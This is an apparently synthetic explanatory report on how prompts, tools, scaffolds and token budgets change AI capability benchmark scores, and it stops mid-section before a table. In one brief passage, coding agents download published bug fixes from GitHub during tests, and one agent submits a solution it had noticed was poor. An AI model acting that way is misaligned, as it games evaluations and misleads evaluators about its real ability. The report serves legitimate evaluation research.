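# Estimating AI Models' Capabilities from Tests with Different Prompts, Tools and Scaffolds

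## What does a capability estimate measure?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as answering exam questions, repairing software or finding security holes. Evaluators usually run the model on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, and report the percentage of tasks it solved. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model, and leaderboards rank models by them. The percentage depends on the model, but also on the instructions the evaluators wrote, the software they wrapped around the model, how long they let it run and how many tries they allowed.

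In this report, the *model* is the trained language model at a stated reasoning setting (many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering). On its own, it reads text and produces more text. A *scaffold* is the software that lets the model act. It sends the prompts, carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results, and trims the conversation when it grows too long. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a scaffold more loosely, as additional software around an AI system that helps it perform a task. Many papers call the scaffold a "harness", which causes some confusion because that word can also mean the test suite that runs and scores the tasks, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out. A *system* is one particular model in one particular scaffold.

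*Assistance* is the widest of these terms. It covers everything an evaluation supplies beyond the model and the task. Suppose the task is to repair a program that adds up invoices and gets the total wrong. Assistance could take any of these forms:

| Form of assistance | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt wording | "Fix the bug", or "Reproduce the error first, then fix it, then run the program again" |
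| Tools | The model can run commands in a terminal and edit files |
| Agent loop | Software returns the result of each command to the model and asks for the next step |
| Token budget | The attempt ends after 200,000 tokens (word fragments), or after 5 million |
| Repeated attempts | The model gets five fresh tries, and one success is enough |
| Hints | The prompt names the file that contains the bug |
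| Feedback | After a wrong submission, the model learns that it was wrong and may continue |

*Elicitation* is the work people do after training to get a model's best performance, and much of it consists of trying better assistance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists most of the techniques in the rows above, as well as set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers.

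### The simplest agent loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the loop that most scaffolds elaborate on. Its first experiments gave a model three commands, which let it search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on that page, and finish with an answer. A model could use them to answer a question such as which river runs through the city where Marie Curie was born.

1. The scaffold sends the model the question, along with a few worked examples that show the format.
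2. The model writes a "thought": it needs Curie's birthplace first. A thought has no effect on the outside world. It only adds text that the model will read at later steps.
3. The model writes an action, a search for "Marie Curie".
4. The scaffold runs the search and appends the result, the first five sentences of the page, as an "observation".
5. The scaffold sends the whole text, now longer, back to the model, which writes another thought and another action, this time a search for "Warsaw".
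6. The cycle repeats until the model issues the finish command with its answer, the Vistula, or runs out of steps.

Yao and colleagues compared this loop with other ways of prompting the same model, Google's PaLM-540B, without changing its weights. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the loop slightly lowered the model's score, from 28.7% with a plain prompt to 27.4%. The score rose to 35.1% when a majority vote among 21 sampled answers replaced any run that didn't finish within seven steps. On the fact-checking benchmark Fever, the model scored 57.1% with the plain prompt and 60.9% with the loop.

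Evaluators still use the design. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, a documentation page for the institute's evaluation software, describes a loop that runs until the model calls a "submit" tool, and recommends it as the baseline for judging more complicated agents. If the model stops using tools without submitting, the scaffold sends a message encouraging it to continue. If the conversation fills the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once), the run ends by default, but the evaluator can have old material summarised or dropped instead. The evaluator can also allow more than one attempt, in which case the scaffold checks each submission against the real scoring rule and lets the model continue after a wrong one. That setting changes two rows of the table above, because the model gets more attempts and is told whether its answer was right.

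### A score as evidence

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The framework distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. A test measures only performance, so inferring a model's competence from its success rate under one set of conditions requires an assumption about how competence produces performance.

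Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators make this assumption all the time without stating it. On their view an evaluation is an inference, and a score is evidence for a capability only under some theory of what being capable at the task means. The theory behind most benchmark reports is classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams taken by people. It treats the observed score $\phi$ as a true score $\theta$ plus an error $\epsilon$:

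$$\phi = \theta + \epsilon$$

The error averages zero and has no connection with $\theta$, so the average over enough questions converges on the true score. This is fairly reasonable for people, whose slips are more or less random. Jo and Wilson think it fails for language models, because changes of wording or settings push their scores in a consistent direction. For a single question $i$ they propose something closer to

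$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the way the question is phrased, $h$ stands for settings such as the randomness of sampling, and $c$ for context such as the system prompt. The functions $s$, $r$ and $g$ are shifts, and repetition doesn't cancel them. Say a model's true score is 60% and a badly chosen system prompt costs it 8 points. Ten thousand questions under that prompt will produce a very precise 52%.

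To recover the true score, an evaluator must assume that the shifts average out over some natural range of conditions, and then sample from that range. Benchmarks rarely do this even for phrasing. Each question typically has one wording, and the same few people wrote them all. So the evaluator must decide which conditions to average over and which to hold fixed. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to record that decision on an "Evaluation Card" that also states what a higher score is supposed to mean, what structure the tasks have, and whether the conclusions hold under a different theory. Their own experiments include a case where they don't. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but under item response theory, which accounts for question difficulty, its estimated ability was lower on sarcasm because those questions were easier.

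A team comparing two versions of its own system under one unchanged set-up can, it seems, treat a benchmark as an engineering tool that needs no theory, so long as it tracks what the team cares about. The set-up shifts both scores by roughly the same amount. This no longer holds when someone uses a score outside that set-up, for instance to compare it with a rival's score from a different one.

Assistance can also change which capability a test measures. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a data-collection task at three levels of scaffolding. At the first level, the scaffold performs every critical step and the model fills in templates, and the models tie. At the last level, the model does everything, including writing out and submitting the cleaned records, and the models' scores differ. But for the weakest models, a low score at that level could result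 from bad decisions or from failure to copy out the records. A middle level separates these two causes by having the scaffold do the mechanical work while the model only decides whether to retry or skip after a fault.

### Three quantities

Write $y(m,s)$ for the share of tasks that model $m$ solves in scaffold $s$, averaged over repeated runs, with the rest of the assistance held fixed. People who ask how good a model is may want any of three things:

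- the performance of one system, $y(m,s)$ for a particular $s$;
- the strength of the model averaged over scaffolds, the mean of $y(m,s)$ across some set of them;
- the best performance attainable with strong elicitation, the maximum of $y(m,s)$ over every scaffold, prompt and budget that somebody could realistically supply.

These can disagree about which of two models is better. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three coding scaffolds on the 45 hardest usable tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They ran five of the models twice in every scaffold. For two of those five, the averages, in tasks solved out of 45, are:

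| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Mean of the three | Best of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27.0 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| HY4-Preview | 23.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 | 25.0 |

The models tie in Claude Code, HY4 leads in mini-SWE-agent and DeepSeek leads in OpenCode. Their mean scores are identical, but DeepSeek has the higher best score. The table shows that these quantities can rank the models differently, but it is too small to support conclusions about these two models. Liu and Han estimate that a test of 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen percentage points between scaffolds only about half the time.

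A company choosing a coding assistant needs the first quantity, which is also the easiest of the three to measure. The company will run one model in one scaffold at a price it can afford, so it has little use for performance under conditions it will never reproduce. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that people read the same published score as a property of the model, as a sign of the field's progress, or as a property of the deployed agent. They argue that only the last reading is well defined.

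Researchers who compare models, for example to find out whether a new training method worked, generally want the second. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of models and scaffolds on medical tasks, formally defines it as the model's effect, which is its mean score across scaffolds and repeated runs minus the overall mean. Estimating it requires running every model with every scaffold, or using a statistical substitute. Putting all the models in one common scaffold needs fewer runs, but as Zhang and colleagues note, the resulting ranking holds only for that scaffold. The average also depends on which scaffolds are in the set. If OpenCode is dropped from the table above, HY4 leads by 24.25 to 22.

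The third quantity, the maximum, matters to people who assess risk. A mediocre score with a weak scaffold is little reassurance that a model couldn't help someone break into a power company's network, because an attacker may build a better scaffold. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have. Nobody observes the maximum directly, but a measured score is a lower bound on it, unless luck inflated the score. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would have produced. The maximum also depends on the user's resources, since, as UK AISI points out, malicious users differ in technical skill, expertise and computing power.

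NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute's January 2026 announcement of draft guidance, lists defining an evaluation's objective in the first group of practices, before running the evaluation. The choice among the three quantities belongs at that stage because it determines which runs an evaluator needs to do.

### When the data cannot answer

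Evaluators often have to compare models using existing runs that someone else chose. Leaderboards mix scaffolds freely, so many comparisons resemble the following hypothetical case. An evaluator wants to know which of two models is better, but has results for model A only in a strong scaffold, where it solved 80% of the tasks, and for model B only in a weak one, where it solved 50%.

Answering requires some way to subtract the scaffold's contribution, and percentage points are awkward for this. A scaffold that adds 30 points to a model at 50% can't add 30 to a model at 80%. Most of the statistical methods in this field therefore work with *log-odds*. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 50% means odds of 1 and 80% means odds of 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

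$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log-odds of success are 0 at a success rate of 50%, about 1.39 at 80%, about −1.39 at 20%, and about 2.94 at 95%. Log-odds have no upper limit, so effects can be added together. An increase of 1 in log-odds raises a success rate of 50% to 73%, 80% to 92%, and 95% to 98%.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, model coding agents this way: a system's log-odds on a task are the model's ability plus the scaffold's ability minus the task's difficulty. Applied to the constructed case, with every task equally hard, the two results give one equation:

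$$(\text{A} - \text{B}) + (\text{strong} - \text{weak}) = 1.39$$

It has two unknowns, the difference between the models and the difference between the scaffolds. Any value for one is acceptable if the other makes up the rest. Here are two ways to fill in the missing results, both in perfect agreement with the data:

| | A, strong scaffold | A, weak scaffold | B, strong scaffold | B, weak scaffold |
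| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | 80% | untested | untested | 50% |
| If the scaffolds differ by 2.0 | 80% | 35% | 88% | 50% |
| If the scaffolds differ by 0.5 | 80% | 71% | 62% | 50% |

B is the better model in the second row, and A is in the third. Running more tasks in the same two combinations would only make the 80% and 50% estimates more precise.

Testing B in the strong scaffold would allow a direct comparison there. Alternatively, a third model tested in both scaffolds would provide an estimate of the difference between them. Mixed leaderboards are usable only with this kind of overlap, which can be scarce. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) fits separate model and scaffold effects to the SWE-bench leaderboard using a connected core of just 20 model–scaffold pairs. The same problem arises between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that when a scaffold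 appears on only one benchmark, the data alone can't distinguish its general effect from its effect on that benchmark.

The third-model method also assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally. In Liu and Han's runs, switching from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 14 percentage points and lowered HY4-Preview's by about 6. An evaluator who used DeepSeek to compare the two scaffolds would have predicted a large gain for HY4 instead of a drop.

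## How much do prompts, tools and scaffolds change a score?

Researchers measure the effect of prompts, tools and scaffolds by varying them while keeping the model and tasks the same, then comparing the scores. The differences they find range from undetectable to 28 percentage points for a single model. Much of the disagreement comes from other changes made along with the scaffold, and from variation in scores when the same test is repeated.

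### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found the 28-point difference. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, and answering them takes web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models on 53 questions from GAIA's first level and 86 harder ones from its second, with three attempts at each question, after publicly registering the hypotheses and the analysis plan. Each model worked in three scaffolds:

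- *ReAct*, the loop of thought, action and observation described earlier, in the standard version that comes with UK AISI's evaluation software.
- *Planner–actor–rater*, in which the model writes a short plan, carries it out with tools, then reviews its answer and either accepts it or asks for more work.
- *Planner–executor*, in which the model writes a detailed plan without access to tools, and a fresh prompt then hands it that plan to carry out.

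These are the shares of correct answers at the second level, leaving out runs that a software fault stopped:

| Model | ReAct | Planner–actor–rater | Planner–executor | Best minus worst (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 |
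| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 |

A different model scores highest in each scaffold. Gemini scores 30 points higher than Opus when Gemini runs in planner–executor and Opus runs in ReAct, but the difference is under 4 points when both run in planner–executor.

One reason to treat the 28 points for Opus with caution is the software fault. Partway through the study, Anthropic's servers began reporting failed web requests with an error code that the company's own software library couldn't read. This ended 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, Opus scores 69.8% in planner–actor–rater instead of 83.7%, its gap shrinks to 14 points, and GPT-5.5 takes the lead in that scaffold. Fourteen points is the minimum, since it assumes that Opus would have failed every lost run. But 28 may be too high, because the fault struck when the software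 had trimmed earlier web addresses out of a long conversation, and long conversations probably come disproportionately from hard questions.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct kept its standard set, which includes a web browser that the model operates step by step. The two planning scaffolds had a search tool instead, plus a text editor. Models made 22 tool calls per attempt at the second level in ReAct, 9 in planner–actor–rater and 6 in planner–executor, roughly as expected if one search replaces several browser actions. Only the planning scaffolds have identical tools and so allow a clean comparison of structure, and Opus's scores in those two differ by about 1 point. Most of its 28 points could therefore be due to the search tool. But the search tool can't explain every model's differences, because with the same tools Haiku scores 26 points lower in planner–executor than in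 planner–actor–rater, and Gemini scores 11 points higher.

Finally, Starace turned reasoning off for all five models to control costs, which departed from the registered plan. Most users run these models with reasoning on. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may supply some of the thinking it would otherwise do unprompted. If so, the gaps would be smaller in ordinary use, but the experiment didn't test this.

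Chance alone would produce a positive gap in the last column, because the best of three scores minus the worst can never be negative. No two of GPT-5.5's three scaffolds differ detectably when compared directly, even though its 5.8-point gap has a 95% interval of 1.9 to 13.2, which would normally suggest a real effect.

### Are stronger models less sensitive?

Starace predicted that the three flagship models (Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5) would show smaller gaps than Sonnet and Haiku, reasoning that a capable model needs less help. At the first level, the Claude models fit this prediction well, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At the second level, Opus has the largest gap of all, and Starace rejected the prediction. The prediction also fails in log-odds, where Opus's gap at the second level is 1.40 and Haiku's is 1.15.

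Starace offers two explanations and says the data aren't enough to choose between them. Scaffolding may matter more for strong models once the tasks are hard enough, because a poor scaffold then leaves more of their ability unused. Or strong models may simply score near the maximum on easy questions, where no scaffold can add much.

The rejection depends heavily on Opus, the model most affected by the fault and the tool difference. In the table above, Gemini and GPT-5.5 have smaller gaps than Haiku and Sonnet, as predicted. The study does firmly establish that the scaffold effect varies between models. A regression that allowed each model its own scaffold effects fitted the data far better than one with a common effect, whether or not Starace included the faulty runs.

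Older coding results fit the original prediction better. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects SWE-bench scores that various teams reported. GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, even though that range combines two versions of the model. Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which is about a hundred lines of code, and 77.6% in the much more elaborate OpenHands. The scores come from separate projects with separate settings, so they at best suggest that scaffolds make less difference for newer models.

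*Harness-Bench* (2026) is a more systematic test, but its results are ambiguous. It covers ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, and correlates each model's average score with the spread of its results across scaffolds. When a task counts as solved at a score of 0.8 or more, the correlation is −0.73, so stronger models vary less. When only full marks count, the correlation is +0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models. Anyone claiming that scaffolds are becoming less important should probably check whether the result holds at different thresholds.

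### Claude Code and Codex against plainer scaffolds

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported a much smaller scaffold effect in February 2026. It wanted to know whether its general-purpose scaffolds were limiting models' performance, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds they build for their own models.

METR already had results for Claude Opus 4.5 in a ReAct loop and for GPT-5 in a scaffold called Triframe. Before each action, Triframe prompts the model to give strategic advice, propose several actions in parallel, and then rate them. It carries out only the highest-rated action. METR added runs of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system is expected to complete half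 the time.

To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR used bootstrapping, which draws many new samples at random from the existing results and recalculates the comparison each time. A clearly better scaffold would win in nearly every sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, so there is almost no evidence that either is better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may be better, but the difference is not statistically significant.

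One worry was that the commercial scaffolds had run out of tokens, because they use more. Opus 4.5 had a limit of 8 million tokens, and its results in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off by that point. METR therefore repeated the Claude Code measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

The transcripts suggest why Claude Code and Codex gained nothing despite all the engineering behind them. People mostly use these products interactively, checking the work and replying. In METR's automated runs, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan, noticed at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR also says that its adaptations of both products were still rough and that extra prompting against giving up early might help moderately. It says OpenAI's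 specialised GPT-5-Codex model might do better in Codex than GPT-5 does, but doubts that switching would more than double the time horizon.

### Why the two studies differ

The difference may come from the tasks. GAIA questions depend on finding information, so switching from a browser to a search tool can change scores a lot. METR's suite focuses on software work, which an agent can mostly do through a command line, and every scaffold in the comparison provided adequate tools for that.

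The comparisons also used different baselines. Starace's largest gaps compare a model's best scaffold with its worst. METR compared a commercial scaffold with a default that already suited the model, since its preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 the reverse. The published comparison leaves out this difference between ReAct and Triframe, which is also a scaffold effect and varies by model.

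Reasoning may also matter. Starace tested models with reasoning turned off, while METR designed Triframe around reasoning models. Liu and Han turned reasoning off for one small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on their 45 hard coding tasks. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode. The evidence is weak with so few tasks, but it suggests that a scaffold comparison made without reasoning may not hold when reasoning is on.

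The outcomes also can't be compared directly. Starace reports percentage points of accuracy on a fixed set of questions, while METR reports a duration estimated from tasks of very different lengths. The uncertainty in such an estimate could easily hide an improvement of a few points in accuracy.

Other coding studies mostly agree with METR. Besides their 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han ran four models on 445 scorable tasks from the same benchmark. They compared each pair of their three scaffolds on each model, and in eight of the twelve comparisons they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

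The study also reran the same systems, which most studies don't do, and counted how many tasks changed from pass to fail or back. At the median, a rerun changed 13% of outcomes on the hard tasks, a change of scaffold also changed 13%, and a change of model changed 26%. Single runs can mislead even on the larger set. On the first run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. On the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, which would have looked like a statistically significant scaffold effect without the first run.

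*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested the common belief that a developer's own scaffold gets more out of its model than a neutral one. On 80 private coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents, an open alternative. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. With Opus, however, Anthropic's scaffold scored 9 points lower than deepagents on the 61 tasks from real code repositories and 24 points higher on the 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the data and presents the difference as something to replicate. If the difference holds up, a scaffold's average effect depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model.

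When coding scaffolds make a large difference, the cause is often mechanical and identifiable. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, and Liu and Han traced the loss to responses that hit the maximum length. Claude Code prompts the model to continue after such a cut-off, but OpenCode doesn't, and 34 of its attempts ended that way. Of those, 33 failed. Raising the limit recovered some of the lost tasks, but the gain was not statistically significant.

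*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a bigger effect when the model could take in only 20,480 tokens at once, very little for an agent that reads source code. One version of the scaffold supplied the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the space filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second version raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169, and the same settings also helped three other models without retuning. So when space is short, a model's score depends on how its scaffold manages the conversation, but with ample space the score may vary little between many scaffolds.

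### When the order of models changes

An effect that is the same for every model would leave rankings alone. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* includes a small test of this on tau-bench, where an agent deals with requests from a simulated customer and the scorer checks the final state of the company's database. Tau-bench comes with four scaffolds. In *tool-calling* the model uses its built-in format for calling tools, *few-shot* adds worked examples, *act* has the model write each action as text, and *react* adds a written thought before each action. Three models each attempted the same 15 retail tasks in all four:

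| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool-calling | 73.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Few-shot | 73.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Act | 66.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| React | 53.3% | 46.7% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o ties for first place under the act scaffold and comes last under react. Its score changes by 27 points between its best and worst scaffolds, which differ only in one command-line setting.

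This is weak evidence about any particular ranking. One task is worth 6.7 points, so GPT-4o is last in react by a single task. Sonnet scored 73.3% in the tool-calling scaffold and 86.7% in a rerun, and none of the three models shows a statistically significant difference between its best and worst scaffolds. The few-shot row may be less reliable still, because other researchers found that tau-bench's official worked examples overlap with its test tasks, though in the airline part of the benchmark and not the retail part used here. The most believable pattern in the table is that react is the worst scaffold for all three models, which wouldn't by itself change their order.

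Wider comparisons also find that rankings change. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tests 66 combinations of model and scaffold on three sets of tasks, and finds that both the ranking of models and the best scaffold for a given model depend on the kind of task. A few combinations stayed ahead on all three sets. The paper uses matched transcripts to link much of the variation to mundane features of the scaffolds: how they report a failed command to the model, whether they resume interrupted work, and how they determine that a task is finished. The study ran each task only once and didn't fully match the settings, so some of the changes in ranking are presumably noise.

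### Adding and removing tools

Changing a whole scaffold changes its prompts, tools and loop at once. To isolate the effect of tools, Liu and Han removed tools from Claude Code while keeping the rest of the scaffold and the model, Claude Opus 5, the same. With all its tools, Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks. Removing either the file-editing tools or the shell, which runs commands, changed the result by at most one task.

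This is probably because these tools can replace one another. A model without an editing tool can still change a file by running a command. This also fits the near-tie between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a shell.

Tools that bring in new information are different because they can change what a test measures. In early runs, Liu and Han let their agents use the internet, and in 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix for the bug from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. Scores from the discarded runs would mostly have measured whether the agent could find an existing fix.

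How much tools change a score depends on whether they supply something that the task requires and the model lacks. In the original ReAct experiments, access to Wikipedia helped on one benchmark but not on the other. Scores labelled "with tools" and "without tools" are therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator lists the tools and says what the agent could access through them.

### Prompt wording and answer format

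*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studied benchmarks that measure safety-related behaviour, such as bias and truthfulness, instead of skill at long tasks. Several of its experiments also apply to capability tests, because they isolate changes in wording that a scaffold normally makes unseen.

One experiment varied the instructions for reviewing an answer while keeping the number of calls to the model the same. It used 300 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias in which each question comes with a short passage. Sometimes the passage contains the answer, and sometimes the right response is that nobody can tell. The review instructions ranged from passing the answer along unchanged to searching aggressively for bias. The mildest instruction that asked for an actual review changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points. The aggressive wording lowered accuracy for all six models,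 including by 2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 13 for GPT-5.2 and 22 for Mistral Large 2. It pushed models towards "cannot be determined" even when the passage gave the answer. Gringras reports these figures as descriptive, without significance tests.

A more neutral change of wording had a much smaller effect. When Gringras added an instruction to reason through the question, accuracy on 200 items from three benchmarks changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points across five models.

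The form of the answer had a larger effect than most of the scaffolds. Gringras took 220 questions and gave each one to five models twice, once with multiple-choice options and once without. The table shows the share of safe or correct responses, along with a general-knowledge test, MMLU, for comparison:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Multiple choice | Open answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy items | Disagreeing with the user's stated opinion | 33.7% | 53.3% |
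| BBQ | Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The format also changed the order of the models. On the sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% with answer options, but Opus led by 75% to 60% without them. Part of these differences comes from the scoring, because a program extracts the chosen letter from a multiple-choice response, while another language model judges an open-ended response. Gringras doesn't separate the effect of the scoring method from that of the question format. Some of the MMLU difference also comes from questions whose wording makes little sense without the options.

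The main experiment compared four ways of running six models on four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored responses. With plain prompting, 75.9% of responses were safe. The rate was 75.1% with a ReAct loop and 75.0% with a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer. Only the fourth method, called map-reduce, made a clear difference on average, lowering the rate to 68.6%.

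Map-reduce splits a question into parts, works on them in separate calls to the model, and then combines the results. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so those calls answered a different kind of question from the benchmark's. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions and five models, four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in score, and Llama 4 recovered none. Much of the apparent scaffold effect therefore probably came from the change in question format, although restoring the options also changed the prompts in other ways.

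The other scaffolds changed scores little on average, but they had larger effects, in both directions, on some question types and models. On BBQ, the critic raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 96.8% to 98.6% but lowered it on answerable ones from 84.9% to 67.9%. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 17 points and raised Llama 4's by 19.

This study is too narrow to show that ReAct loops make little difference in general. Its benchmarks consist of single questions that a model can answer in one response. The loop offered only a calculator, a text search over the prompt and a scratchpad, and the models called a tool in about a quarter of the runs. A loop with tools can help much more on GAIA, where the answer has to come from outside the model.

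### Help with part of the task

An evaluator can also help a model in steps, doing more of the work for it at each step. The data-collection benchmark in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* does this with three levels of scaffolding. In one test, seven models gathered records that contained duplicates, with five runs each. When the scaffold performed every critical step, all seven submitted identical, perfect sets of records. When the models did everything themselves, four were still perfect, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero.

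The middle level, where models only choose whether to retry or skip, helps explain such zeros. At that level, Llama's runs collected about 83% of the records. On its own, Llama fetched records but then submitted an empty set, so it failed at writing out and submitting the results.

But the middle level was useless for comparing how well models handle faults. In 120 runs, no model chose to skip, and they all got about the same share of the records. Partial help can separate models only if it leaves them a decision that they make differently. An evaluator can easily check beforehand whether the choice affects the score, by running fixed rules such as "always retry" and "always skip" through the same task.

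## How much does a larger token budget change a score?

When a model reaches its token budget, the scaffold ends the run, and an unfinished task counts as a failure even if the model was one command away from solving it. Quadrupling the budget barely changed METR's result for Claude Code, but on some other benchmarks a larger budget raises scores by ten points or more. An evaluator can use a single set of long runs to find out whether a larger budget makes much difference.

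### The cumulative success curve

The evaluator gives every run the same large budget and records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. A run that first succeeded after 3 million tokens would have succeeded under a limit of 4 million and failed under a limit of 2 million. One set of long runs therefore gives a score for every smaller budget. The plot of those scores against the budget is called the cumulative success curve.

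Suppose a model makes five runs at a task with a limit of 10 million tokens. In four of them it first succeeds after 0.8, 1.5, 3 and 7 million tokens, and in the fifth it never does:

| Token budget | 0.5M | 1M | 2M | 3M | 5M | 10M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs solved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Score | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from UK AISI, define the curve as

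$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $s_i$ is the best score that run $i$ reaches, and $\kappa_i$ is the token count at which it first reaches that score. The term $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ equals 1 if that happened within the budget $t$ and 0 otherwise. The curve can never fall, because a success still counts if the model later replaces it with a wrong answer.

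This shortcut assumes that a model works the same way whatever its limit. METR (2026), in a review of capability metrics, points out that this assumption fails if the model plans around its limit, as a person would work differently with a week than with a day. A model told it has 10 million tokens might begin with a slow, thorough search, so the curve would understate what it can do with 1 million. METR thinks evaluators should ideally tell agents their budget, but says it is unclear how big the effect is.

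Another way to build a budget curve is to interrupt the model. *LLM Complexity* (2026) cuts off one long piece of reasoning at limits from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens and asks for an answer at each limit. This produces an answer at every budget, whereas the cumulative curve counts only answers the model chose to submit. The interrupted curve can fall as the budget grows, because further reasoning may turn a right answer into a wrong one.

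To judge whether a curve is still rising when the budget runs out, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $y$ is the score in percentage points. Dividing by $\log_{10} 2$, about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. In the five-run example, the score rises from 60% to 80% over the last doubling, so $g_{\text{cap}}$ is about 66 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as plateaued if $g_{\text{cap}}$ is below 1.

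The threshold is so strict that, with 100 tasks and five runs per task, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to classify a curve as still growing. With 12 tasks, a single late success gives a $g_{\text{cap}}$ of about 5.5.

### Larger budgets on five benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, using one ReAct scaffold and token limits well above the usual ones. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary that the model wrote. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a second language model ended the run if three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

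Each model made five runs at every task without feedback and five with oracle feedback, which means that the scaffold tells the model whether its submission was correct. Without feedback, the model saw only a message that its answer had been saved. The gains below are averages over the models and both conditions:

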